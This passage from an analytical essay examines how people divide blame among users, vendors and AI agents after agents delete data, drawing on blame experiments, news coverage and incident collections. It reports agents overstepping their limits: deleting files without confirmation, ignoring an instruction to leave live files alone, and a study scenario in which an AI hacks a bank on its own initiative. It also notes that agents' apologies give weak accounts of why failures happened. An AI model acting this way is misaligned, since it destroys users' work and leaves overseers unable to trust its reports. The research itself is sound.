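2. Intent: did the party want the harm to happen? Neither did. If someone had wiped the folder on purpose, observers would consider that person's reasons instead of the next two steps.
3. Obligation: should the party have prevented it? The photographer owed the couple their pictures, so she had a duty to look after them. The vendor's duty is less settled, but it would be stronger if the vendor had advertised the agent as safe to leave unattended.
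4. Capacity: could the party have prevented it? A second drive would have been enough, provided that the photographer knew she needed one. The vendor could have added a confirmation step, and it probably knew more than she did about how the agent behaves.

Both parties deserve some blame by this test, and blaming one does not excuse the other. But an observer who never thinks of the vendor may blame only the photographer. Hindsight bias affects the last two steps because, when the deletion looks foreseeable, it seems that both parties should have known to prevent it.

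Some psychologists think people often blame first and reason afterward. Strohmaier and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Mark Alicke in which people thought a speeding driver played a larger role in causing an accident if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents. If Alicke is right, readers who look down on vibe coders will find the photographer's missing backup decisive, and readers who distrust AI companies will say the same about the missing confirmation step.

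### Who gets the extra blame

None of these experiments shows that people prefer to blame users. The researchers in the bias studies chose in advance whether participants would judge a city, a farmer, a physician or a director. The city in Kamin and Rachlinski's study saved money by leaving out a precaution, so it resembles a vendor at least as much as a user. After an agent deletes data, hindsight makes both the user's missing backup and the vendor's missing confirmation step look negligent. Fischhoff recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that hindsight led people to blame both the navy commander Husband Kimmel and President Roosevelt for missing the signals before Pearl Harbor.

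Hindsight is also most likely to change a verdict when the precaution was a close call, as it was in the bridge operator's case. In the invented example from the economic argument, a $10 backup cuts the expected losses of a user who runs 1,000 sessions a year from $200 to $100 a year, so it was clearly worth having before anything went wrong. The vendor's guardrail is a closer call, since it saves only 1.6 times its cost if users already keep backups. With these numbers, hindsight would be more likely to change people's minds about the vendor than about the user.

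Something other than hindsight must therefore direct blame towards users, and the experiments offer only indirect clues about what it is. One possibility is that users' mistakes are more visible than companies'. Fischhoff's students could give new importance only to facts in the passage. A story about the photographer will probably mention her missing backup, but it may leave out the meeting where the vendor decided against a confirmation step.

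The order of events may also affect blame. Fischhoff suggests that people who know an outcome may reason backwards from it. Starting from the empty folder, they would reach the agent's command first, then the photographer's request, and the vendor's design choices only if they kept going. This would make them more likely to blame whoever acted last, but Fischhoff did not test that.

People may also blame the party whose better choice is easiest to imagine. In Baron and Hershey's gambles, participants rated a man's decision to take a certain $200 lower if they knew that the gamble would have won (9.3) than if they knew that it would have lost (15.1). With a backup, the photographer would obviously still have the pictures. A confirmation step might have saved them, unless she had clicked "yes" without reading it, and nobody can say whether more safety training would have stopped the agent.

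Blame may also depend on what people expect of each party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites Valerie Hans's finding that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also more suspicious of injured people who sued. In the heart case, Aiyer and colleagues' participants rated the physician's and the patient's decisions almost equally when the operation succeeded, but when it failed they rated the physician's lower, at 0.45 against 0.90. If failure generally counts more heavily against experts, it should hurt a vendor more than an ordinary user who loses her own files. But the photographer lost someone else's pictures, and Crane lost his customers' records, so observers may hold them to a professional's standard too.

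## Experiments on blame when an AI system is involved

When an AI system contributes to an accident, people can blame the system itself as well as its user and its vendor. Researchers have studied how people assign blame among the three since at least 2018, first with automated cars and more recently with agents. The results contradict the simple claim that people blame users. They also suggest that a vendor can escape blame when people blame the agent instead.

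### When a driver and a car both fail

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a standby driver who can take over, and each can be a human or a machine. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020.

In some of the stories, only the standby driver makes a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the car would have missed. Participants blamed whoever swerved, with no significant difference between human and machine. The researchers combined blame ratings for the car and its manufacturer, which in one experiment were about 22 out of 100 when the machine had driven correctly and about 78 when it had swerved. Because this blame depends on how the machine drives, it gives the manufacturer a reason to improve its product.

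In other stories both drivers fail. The main driver heads for the pedestrian and the standby driver does nothing. A fully automated car that made this mistake alone scored 75.6. The same failure scored 59.5 when a human on standby had also missed the pedestrian, and 48.5 when the human was driving and the machine was on standby. The humans scored a little over 70 in both roles. A human's mistake therefore took between a fifth and a third off the blame for the car and its manufacturer, even though the machine had done nothing better. (The gap disappeared in a third experiment, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.)

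Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient with companies whose cars share control with a human. They saw the same pattern after the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, when the press spread an unfounded rumor that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film.

The PocketOS deletion has the same structure, since the agent guessed and Crane had no separate backup. If the result carries over to agents, a vendor benefits when the user also makes a mistake. A vendor could even cause more of what users do to count as a mistake by telling them to supervise everything the agent does, which few will manage.

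### An agent that robs a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies based on a story much closer to an agent failure. A man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". It hacks into hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions. Brown never asks for anything illegal. British and American adults read the story online and rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less.

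In the first study, 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and Brown's at 45. Their explanations most often concerned what each party had intended or could have foreseen.

The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into the bank, and the blame ratings reversed, to 86.7 for Brown and 47.4 for the AI. In another, he only tells it that he has political ambitions and wants to fund a campaign. The AI decides by itself that money would bring it influence, and hacks the bank to get some. Brown still received a rating of 49.4, almost the same as when he had asked for money. This version is the closest these studies come to a moral crumple zone, because Brown had very little control over what happened. But participants varied widely in how much they blamed him, and on average they blamed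 the AI much more.

In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. An AI system tells Brown to generate money quickly, and he decides to hack the bank. Brown's blame rating was 93.9, 20 points higher than the AI's had been for the same decision. The AI's rating for its vague instruction was 25.9, about half of Brown's earlier rating for his. When the AI explicitly ordered the hack and Brown carried it out, his rating was 87.1 and the AI's was 57.3.

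People therefore seem to blame a human more than an AI for the same conduct. But in the swapped stories, the AI wanted the money for its own political campaign, and some participants may have blamed it less because they did not find it believable.

### Adding the vendor to the story

None of these versions mentioned the company that made the AI. Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, with 159 participants after exclusions, added this developer to the story. In one version, Brown orders the hack. The developer had found in testing that its system could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, Brown only asks for money, and the developer had skipped safety tests that experts say could have predicted the failure.

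| Story | User's blame | AI's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 86.7 | 47.4 | not mentioned |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored its tests | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | not mentioned |
| User asks for money, developer skipped its tests | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

When Brown had asked only for money, participants blamed the developer most. Brown's blame rating fell from 49.7 to 36.4, while the AI's did not change significantly. The fall is surprising because Brown has a new fault in the longer story. He leaves the AI unsupervised while he goes grocery shopping, although the developer expects users to watch it continuously. When Brown had ordered the hack, participants did not blame him less because of the developer's carelessness.

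The fall in his rating was barely statistically significant, and it comes from comparing two separate studies whose participants were about 38 and 46 years old on average. The gap between the developer and the user in the fourth study is far larger and doesn't depend on comparing separate studies.

These results seem to conflict with the car experiments, where a human who failed to supervise the machine took more blame than the machine and its manufacturer. But a standby driver sits in the car and has the last chance to prevent the crash, whereas Brown was in a shop. The developer's fault was also much clearer in Brown's case. Crane's case falls in between, because he could not have stopped a nine-second deletion but could have prepared for one.

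The fourth study is also relevant to the worry that companies will stop looking for dangers if the public punishes those that find them. Participants thought the developer that had run tests was better able to foresee the harm than the one that had skipped them (80.8 against 61.7), but they did not blame it significantly more. The two stories differ in other ways, including what Brown asked for, so this result is only mildly reassuring for a company like Anthropic, which released its model and published a warning about it.

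A more serious gap is that both developers in Carro and Lagnado's studies were careless. The economic argument depends on whether a vendor that had built a good guardrail would have received less blame for the same accident, and the studies didn't test this. The car experiments suggest that it would have, since the machine and its manufacturer received little blame when the machine had driven correctly.

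In their fifth study, with 160 participants, they again left the company out and split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Anthropic's model and Anysphere's Cursor divide work in a similar way, although participants rated software, not companies. When Brown had asked only for money, the tool was rated 79.3, the model 69.9 and Brown 28.2. His rating fell by more than it had when the story included a negligent developer, even though nobody in this version had done anything worse. Describing how the system worked was apparently enough to draw attention away from him. Readers of a short account that treats the agent as a single thing may therefore blame the user more than readers of a detailed one.

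An earlier study found a similar result for payment, which is different from blame. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2023) asked 572 people how much users and developers should pay in legal damages across 37 scenarios. Participants expected both to pay, and developers to pay more.

### Where the agent's blame goes

An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages, so a jury that thinks the agent was at fault has to do something else with that judgment. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, the November 2026 study of mock jurors, tested what people do. Its 199 American participants each judged two of four stories about accidental harm:

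- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition damages his kidneys by fasting on a friend's advice, alongside an AI-written diet.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers.
- An agent deletes a business's data while trying to fix a slow website.

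Participants in the experiment first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the vendor (the company that had developed and deployed the system). They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law turns these percentages into money, and could revise their answers.

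In the first phase, 36% of participants (69 of the 190 who passed an attention check on both stories) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. Participants did so in 40% of answers about the novel and 37% about the deletion, but in only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet. Participants therefore blamed the AI mostly in stories where its vendor could also be at fault. In the kidnapping and diet stories, the researchers had ruled out the vendor's product as a cause.

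"Blame leakage" is the study's term for the shift of this blame to the user or the victim. For example, three participants who judged the leaked novel case all gave the same answer in the first phase but diverged afterwards.

| Share of fault | Victim | User | Vendor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, all three | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| Second phase, participant A | 10% | 35% | 55% | none |
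| Second phase, participant B | 12% | 41% | 47% | none |
| Second phase, participant C | 25% | 45% | 30% | none |

Participant A gave the AI's entire share of the fault to the vendor. Participant B increased everyone else's share proportionally. Participant C added more than the AI's entire share to the user and the victim together, which left the vendor with less fault than before.

Whether participant B's answer counts as leakage depends on the standard. Under the stricter one, the vendor should take responsibility for everything the AI did wrong, as an employer answers for an employee. By that standard, blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Under the other standard, blame leaks only if the user or the victim receives more than a proportional increase, which happened in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

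The lower figure is better evidence that people actively favor vendors, because it excludes those who kept the balance they had already chosen. But the difference between the two standards also matters for safety spending. Suppose a court based damages directly on these shares, and the vendor was the one in the invented example from the economic argument. The vendor would not build the guardrail if it had to pay 30%, 40% or 47% of the loss, but it might if it had to pay 55%.

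The data-loss story is the one most like PocketOS. Mr. V owns an online electronics store and shares a server with Mr. U, who owns a restaurant. Mr. V manages the server and has ignored two emails recommending a free backup feature and clear labels for the files. Mr. U gives an agent the password and asks it to fix his restaurant's slow website. The agent finds the server full, assumes old order data is no longer needed and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belongs to Mr. V, who loses $100,000.

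Participants were hard on Mr. V for ignoring the emails, but after learning that the AI could not bear fault, they gave him 41.2% of it on average. The other 58.8% went to Mr. U and the vendor together. In 25 of a subset of 46 answers, the vendor's share was between 25% and 50%. Crane's role combines those of Mr. U and Mr. V, because he set the agent to work and lacked the backup.

In their written reasons, participants differed on how they saw the link between an agent and its vendor. One gave the agent 65% of the fault for the deletion and none to the company, which "wasn't directly involved". Another gave the agent 35% but added that the agent could delete files only if the vendor's settings allowed it. A third, writing about the diet, moved the AI's share of the fault to the company: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

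The participants were probably more careful than the average reader of a viral post. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and they had to pass a short course on legal fault first. They also read a list of what each party could and should have done. In the deletion case, they read that the vendor could easily have made the agent ask for consent but had no duty to check who owned the data. People who argue about a real accident have to work this out for themselves, and they often disagree.

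The last phase tested whether people change their findings of fault once they know the financial consequences. Some legal rules have a sharp threshold. Under joint and several liability, for example, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is even slightly at fault, so a vendor with 1% of the fault may have to pay the share of a user who has no money. Participants who learned about such a rule changed their findings enough to cross its threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that did not learn about the thresholds. A pooled analysis found a small shift in the victim's favor.

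The study recommends joint and several liability for careless vendors and careless users. The vendor would then have to cover the share of fault shifted to a user who cannot pay, but not the share shifted to the victim. The study acknowledges that this would be expensive for small vendors. A vendor's share of the blame is also a poor guide to its share of the damages, because the same verdict could make it pay a tenth of them in one state and almost all of them in another.

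### Why the results conflict

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) reviewed earlier research and found that people mostly blame AI systems less than they blame humans. But they also cite studies in which people forgave a human but not a machine for the same action. In the studies Carro and Lagnado list, people blamed machines more in some settings and humans more in others.

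Part of the explanation is that the studies describe different kinds of wrongdoing. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in three studies that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. This fits Brown's case, where the user took most of the blame for ordering a crime and the AI took more for choosing one, and the car crashes in which only one driver failed. It doesn't explain the crashes in which both failed, or why Brown received more blame than the AI for the same decision to hack.

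*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) studied whether people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind, using data from early 2022, before ChatGPT. In one experiment, 101 people read about a video service whose AI had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. Half were told that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. This group assigned 10.2% of the responsibility to the AI and 23.2% to the company, compared with 5.8% and 29.5% in the group that read about the same AI without a name or personality.

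This is weak evidence that a vendor escapes blame when its product seems human. Joo used one-sided tests, and neither difference would have been significant by the usual standard in a two-sided test. The shares of blame also had to add up to 100%, so any increase in Tony's share had to reduce someone else's. In another experiment, 163 people rated each party separately on a seven-point scale, with no fixed total. A humanlike AI again received more blame. The company's rating was also slightly higher, at 6.04 against 5.63, though that difference could be due to chance.

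How much the mock jurors blamed the AI was at most weakly related to how much mind they saw in AI systems. But they were rating the minds of systems they used in daily life, while Joo's participants rated the AI in the story. A juror might think of ChatGPT as a mindless tool and still see intention in an agent that decides which files to delete.

Studies also differ in which parties they let participants blame. Joo asked about programmers, companies and governments, but not users. Awad and colleagues combined the car with its manufacturer, so their results cannot show whether people distinguish between the two. Carro and Lagnado's first three studies left out the vendor. Participants can only blame the parties listed, so a high rating for "the AI" may partly reflect blame for a company that wasn't listed.

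Results differ again when people judge accidents they were involved in. Joo reports that Dong and Bocian found in 2024 that people blamed an AI for their own misdeeds but not for other people's. By contrast, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) found that when a human and an AI shared responsibility for an error, participants put it on the human, even if that meant blaming themselves. Crane blamed mainly the companies, rather than the AI or himself. These studies are better evidence of how users react to their own accidents than of how the public judges them.

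### Blame that stops at the agent

A vendor cannot count on the public to blame its customers. In these experiments, people blamed users most when those users had ordered the harm or had failed to intervene while driving. When an agent chose the harmful step by itself, people blamed it more than its user, and a clearly careless vendor could get more blame than either. If most real observers judged this way, accidents would affect a vendor's reputation more than people assume when they worry that users will be blamed instead.

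But blaming the agent can protect a vendor just as well as blaming the user. Fault that people assign to the agent adds to the vendor's share of the loss only if they also hold the vendor responsible for that fault. A court makes people choose a person or a company to hold responsible, but nobody makes readers of a news story do so. The participant who gave the agent 65% and the company nothing would probably have left the company's share at zero if no one had explained the law.

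It is hard to say how much protection this gives. When participants rated the AI and its developer on separate scales, they blamed both heavily, which suggests that blaming one does not excuse the other. When participants in Joo's study had to divide 100% of the blame, the company's share fell by about six percentage points, which went to the AI and the other parties. Public anger has no fixed total, but real blame may still be more like the second format, because a headline or a short post usually has room for only one culprit.

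None of these experiments measured what happened after participants assigned blame. A participant could give a developer 82 out of 100 without giving anything up and renew a subscription the same evening, and no company had to respond to the ratings. Participants were also told facts that people dispute after a real accident, such as whether Cursor's guardrails were switched on. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how people divide blame when they know what happened, but much weaker evidence of what a vendor should expect after an accident when the facts are unclear.

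Vendors have some control over how human their agents seem, and a humanlike presentation may affect how carefully users check an agent's work as well as whom they blame for mistakes. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment by the consulting firm BCG in which more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals checked a document that contained several errors. Everyone saw the same document, but some believed that a human colleague had written it, others an AI tool, and others an AI "employee" with a name. Those who thought it came from the AI employee found fewer errors and blamed the AI for mistakes instead of themselves. If this holds for agents that can delete data, a vendor that presents its agent as a colleague will make users less careful, and users will put some of the blame for the resulting accidents on the agent.

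## News coverage and online comment on agent failures

Participants in these experiments read accounts that researchers had written to include the relevant facts. Most people learn about a real agent failure from a headline, a short article or an argument online, where the writer has chosen which facts to include. Those choices can change whom readers blame. The best evidence comes from reports of road crashes.

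### How wording changes blame

In *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) assigned 999 people to read one of three versions of a news story about a driver hitting a pedestrian. One version focused on the pedestrian, one focused on the driver, and one put the crash in the context of other crashes. Participants then divided the blame, chose a punishment for the driver and judged several ways of making roads safer.

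Some of the edits were as small as changing "A pedestrian was hit and killed" to "A pedestrian was hit and killed by a car." Even so, readers of the driver-focused version blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more. Pedal Love's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet based on the study, reports a 30% fall in victim blame. Mentioning other crashes helped readers see causes beyond the two people involved and increased support for sidewalks, crosswalks and lower speeds.

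The finding about remedies is the most useful one for agents. A vendor deciding whether its agent asks for confirmation is a little like an authority deciding where to put crosswalks, because both decisions affect how likely other people are to make mistakes. If the finding also applies to agents, an article that connects one database deletion to similar incidents should make readers more interested in confirmation steps.

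Goddard and colleagues also advised reporters to be careful about which "what ifs" they include. A reporter who mentions that a pedestrian was outside a crosswalk should check whether there was a crosswalk nearby. By the same logic, reporters should find out whether an agent asked before deleting anything if they mention that the user had no backup.

Other parts of the study apply less well to agent failures. The driver and the pedestrian were different people, so wording could shift blame from one to the other. In an agent failure, the user often fills both roles, because the same person started the agent and lost the files. Neither the driver nor the pedestrian made the car, so comparing them cannot show how wording affects blame for a manufacturer. The researchers also measured opinions after a single article and did not track whether anyone later bought a different product.

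It is also unclear which party in a crash the agent resembles. Hannigan (2021), in *Research*, asks why people say that a car hit a person but never that a hammer did. Saying that a person was hit "by a car" mentions the vehicle but not its driver. "Claude deleted the files" similarly leaves out the user and the vendor, but it is fairer than the sentence about the car because the agent chooses its own commands.

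The earlier experiments by Carro and Lagnado, with a separate model and tool, and by Joo, with an AI called Tony, suggest that description affects blame for AI too, but neither used news articles.

### The 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from his project in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he was working on software for analyzing stock options. He had told the agent to make its changes in a test copy and leave the working files alone. It had completed ten such tasks without trouble before it deleted the files during the eleventh.

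Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, traces the deletion to a script the agent wrote. The agent had found that an existing script could not update the test copy, so it wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and erased what it found there. It also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer admitted he had no current copy on a remote server. Antipov adds that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

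That uncertainty soon disappeared from the headlines. On 25 September, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* said that Claude Code had "allegedly" deleted the files. Two days later, the same outlet's *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) dropped "allegedly" and added that the agent had apologized. The headline blamed the agent, but the article's one-line description, "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees", blamed the user. FAFO is crude slang for taking a foolish risk and suffering the consequences.

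The Reddit thread drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. InternetUA quotes a bot-generated summary of the discussion, in which the clear verdict was that the developer had failed to follow basic development practices. The summary doesn't count opinions, and people who discuss Claude on Reddit aren't a representative sample of the public. But the reaction resembles the response to PocketOS, where the most viral reply also blamed the user.

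The commenters were right that a remote copy would have saved most of the work. But the advice to use Git was partly irrelevant, because the project already had a Git history and the script had damaged it. The summary that InternetUA quotes omits the instruction to leave the working files alone, which is the best fact in the developer's favor.

The vendor's safeguards received less attention. Near the end of the article, Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which limits the files its commands can reach, does not work on Windows unless the user has installed WSL2, a system for running Linux inside Windows. The sandbox might have stopped the script if the live project lay outside the area the agent was allowed to change. Antipov then recommends keeping a separate backup and checking deletion commands before they run.

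### The professor's notes

In November, William Baude, a constitutional law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to find a message from Claude saying it had deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023. Claude had found one wrong page reference but had not corrected it. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox, an online storage service, and posted about the incident to warn others.

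Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* calls Claude "rogue" and the deletion accidental in the same headline, and reports in the line below that Baude recovered the files. The Saudi newspaper Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), whose headline means "Claude deletes a university professor's syllabus", never names Anthropic. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) names Anthropic in its headline, but as though it were the tool Baude was using.

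The advice in these articles is odd because Baude had already followed most of it. Sina recommends backups, especially for people who let agents change their files, and the line below the headline of PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) suggests that people who use Claude for routine tasks should take better care of theirs. Baude already had backups, and they worked. It is more puzzling that an agent told to change page numbers could delete documents without asking, but neither Sina nor Al Watan raises this with the company, which could explain it.

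### The television season

*Entire Swedish reality show season lost weeks before premiere* (Euronews, 14 October 2026) reported the loss "amid disputed AI claims". The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet had written that the production company Mastiff gave an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from November to 2027 so that editors could rebuild the episodes from the raw footage.

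TV4 then denied that AI was involved. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster's investigation found human error, and that its program director blamed a failed backup. The investigation was not independent, although its explanation was unflattering to TV4. "Human error" also does not by itself explain why one mistake could erase a finished season.

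*Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) puts TV4's explanation directly below the headline, but the article itself still states that an AI agent deleted the season, which TV4 had denied. It introduces the story as a repeat of the PocketOS deletion, which it describes as an agent wiping out a whole company by deleting its code. That agent had deleted data, not code, and Railway restored it. A reporter who already knows one story about an agent destroying a company's work may find the next one easier to believe.

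This case shows that people do not always blame the user. The first reports blamed an agent that, according to TV4, had nothing to do with the loss. They did not name a vendor, so suspicion fell on AI in general. Such coverage gives individual vendors little reason to spend money on safety, because a company with a careful agent gets the same bad publicity as its careless rivals.

### Who appears in the story

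The six reports below show how the coverage treated the vendor.

| Report | Subject of the headline | Vendor named | Comment from vendor | Remedy recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 files, Antipov | Claude | No | None reported | Separate backup, checks on deletion commands |
| 48,000 files, InternetUA | Claude | Yes | None reported | Git with a remote copy, file recovery software |
| Baude, Sina | The professor | Yes | None reported | Backups, care with permissions |
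| Baude, Al Watan | Claude | No | None reported | Care with permissions |
| TV4, Priestley | AI | None identified | Not applicable | None |
| TV4, Prada | AI | None identified | Not applicable | None |

Three cases illustrate what coverage can look like, but not how often it looks that way. All three were unusual enough to make the news, and two involve the same vendor's product. Estimating that frequency would take a large sample of reports, including some on other vendors' agents and on failures that attracted little attention.

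The four reports on Claude blame the agent and give advice to users. None mentions asking Anthropic for comment. This affects whether blame leads to safer agents, because a reporter's question is one of the few occasions when a vendor has to explain publicly what it will change. The reason may be that several of these articles are rewrites of other articles. Sina carries a story from the technology site IT Home, and InternetUA's source drew on TechRadar. Twenty headlines about one deletion may therefore come from very little original reporting.

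The reporters may have given advice to users because their readers use agents and can make backups but cannot redesign Claude Code. The advice therefore does not prove that the reporters blamed users. But if the road-crash result applies here, readers who see only advice for users may be less inclined to demand anything from vendors.

Some coverage connects one failure to others. PC Format calls Baude's case the latest in a growing series of AI mishaps, and Tom's Hardware makes a similar remark. This context is weaker than that in the road-crash study, because a list of mishaps can leave readers thinking that AI is unpredictable. An article that pointed out that two agents had deleted files without asking for confirmation would identify something for a vendor to fix.

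### The apology as a news story

An agent's apology appeals to reporters because it gives them a line to quote, a character and a way to end the story. Headlines about the 48,000 files quoted "I broke something", and Tom's Hardware's headline about Baude included "You're right to be angry". Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* quoted "Sorry, typo". The PocketOS "confession" had the same appeal.

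These messages contain two things that deserve different amounts of trust. The first is a report of what happened. The model usually has the commands and their results in its context when it writes, so it can often list correctly what it deleted, and the user can check the list. Baude's agent reported the deletion before he noticed it, and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted it to try. This was useful, and vendors should want their agents to do it.

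The other is an explanation of why it happened. In its message to Baude, Claude attributed the deletion to "my own carelessness". Like the PocketOS confession, this is weak evidence about causes because, as *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* points out, the same statistical process produces both an agent's output and its criticism of that output. The message also doesn't identify anything an engineer could fix.

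In the 48,000-file case, the script's log and the developer's own analysis were better evidence of the cause than the agent's message to the developer, which began "Craig, stop and read this" and appealed to headline writers. The log and analysis traced the loss to the junctions, which suggests that a deletion script should remove a junction without following it. This is a more specific repair than telling the agent to be more careful, which is all that a diagnosis of "carelessness" suggests.

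An agent's apology also makes it look able to settle the matter. A person who apologizes may pay for the damage or act differently afterwards. An agent can do neither by itself, but readers may still feel that someone has accepted responsibility, even though nobody at the vendor has said anything. None of these reports includes a test of whether readers react that way.

### Does human language protect vendors?

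Words such as "rogue", "humbled" and "confessed" describe an agent as if it were a person with motives. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury uses the term "moral outsourcing" for the broader habit of blaming technology instead of the people who make or use it. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* extends this idea to agents. It argues that blaming an agent creates a moral crumple zone in reverse, because it assigns responsibility to something that cannot bear it. The paper calls the result "institutional responsibility laundering", whether or not a company intends it.

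The paper's main example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a journalist it loved him and threatened users in February 2023. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could make the model "confused", limited their length and later offered a choice of tones. The paper argues that this vocabulary made some solutions easier to see than others. If Microsoft had described the problem as outputs drifting away from their expected pattern, engineers might have thought sooner of using a separate filter or software to detect the drift.

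The example is suggestive at best. The paper concedes that it cannot show that different wording would have led to different engineering decisions. It also concedes that limiting the length of conversations was a defensible technical fix. Its argument is conceptual and uses no data, and two of its three authors work at the software company Redpanda.

The paper's remedy could also make things worse for users. It would make a named human accountable for everything an agent does, and the paper describes the people escaping responsibility as those who "configure and deploy" the system. At PocketOS, that description fits Crane at least as well as anyone at Anthropic. If reporters wrote that Crane's company deleted the data with Claude, rather than that Claude deleted it, they would no longer be treating the agent as a person, but they would be blaming the user. More precise language helps only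 if it also mentions the vendor's decisions.

A good objection to the whole argument is that "Claude" is a brand. People who read that Claude deleted a professor's syllabus can decide against using Claude without working out who was responsible, or even having heard of Anthropic. Audi lost customers in much the same way. If headlines that name the product drive customers away, its vendor has a reason to prevent failures, no matter how human the language makes the agent sound.

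This reply is probably right for a company that sells an agent under its own name, but it is weaker when several companies contribute to a product. A headline about Claude may do little harm to Anysphere, even if it was Cursor that lacked the confirmation step, and a headline about "AI" may do little harm to any one company. None of these reports covers what customers did next, so they don't show whether the publicity harms vendors.

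Reporters can describe an agent in human terms and still direct attention to its maker. The Tom's Hardware headline *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* uses a more dramatic verb than "deletes". But it also raises the possibility that Anthropic's safety system contributed by switching the user to an older model, which gives the company something specific to investigate.

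Who first reports a failure may matter more than the verb in the headline. The cases of Baude and the 48,000 files began with users' posts, and most of the headlines were about Claude. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* followed Anthropic's disclosure of several incidents involving government websites, and the company was the subject of the headline. This is only one example, but if it is typical, a vendor draws more attention to its own name by disclosing a failure than by leaving a user to report it.

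## What incident records show about causes

News reports often name a cause before anyone has checked it. Researchers have collected hundreds of reported failures, and one team recreated about a hundred of them to test whether the reported cause was right. This research examines what caused the failures and who could have stopped them, but it doesn't measure public blame or what the failures cost the vendors.

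### Three collections

The broadest collection is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which covers agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records, each with a link and a supporting quotation. In 92 of the records nobody had attacked the system, and 87 of those involved real harm.

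Only 38 of these 92 failures were by generative agents, and 34 of those were harmful. In another 44, the system was a physical machine that did not run on generative AI, and in the remaining ten, the AI did not take the harmful action itself.

The registry also has little information about precautions. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether a guardrail worked, and Kumar and colleagues could not establish how much tool access the agent had in any of them. Both facts would help in dividing fault between a vendor and a user.

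Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues, which are public problem reports, that developers had filed on the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding models and tools. Three language models picked out 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. The reviewers rated 326 of these as high or critical severity, meaning that the damage was irreversible or took a lot of manual work to repair. In one case, an agent set up a database costing $375 a month to hold 35 megabytes of data, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

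The agent broke an explicit instruction in 221 of the 547 failures (40%), which seems to clear many users of blame. However, the way the failures were collected and reviewed favors users. People who complain to a vendor usually already think the product is at fault. The reviewers also excluded errors in users' own set-up, so the collection cannot be used to measure how often the set-up was the problem.

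The third collection belongs to ROGUE-AI, a system for rebuilding incidents. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, found 253 reported incidents and judged 199 suitable for rebuilding. Of these, 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database (23 incidents), and taking a drastic step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require (21).

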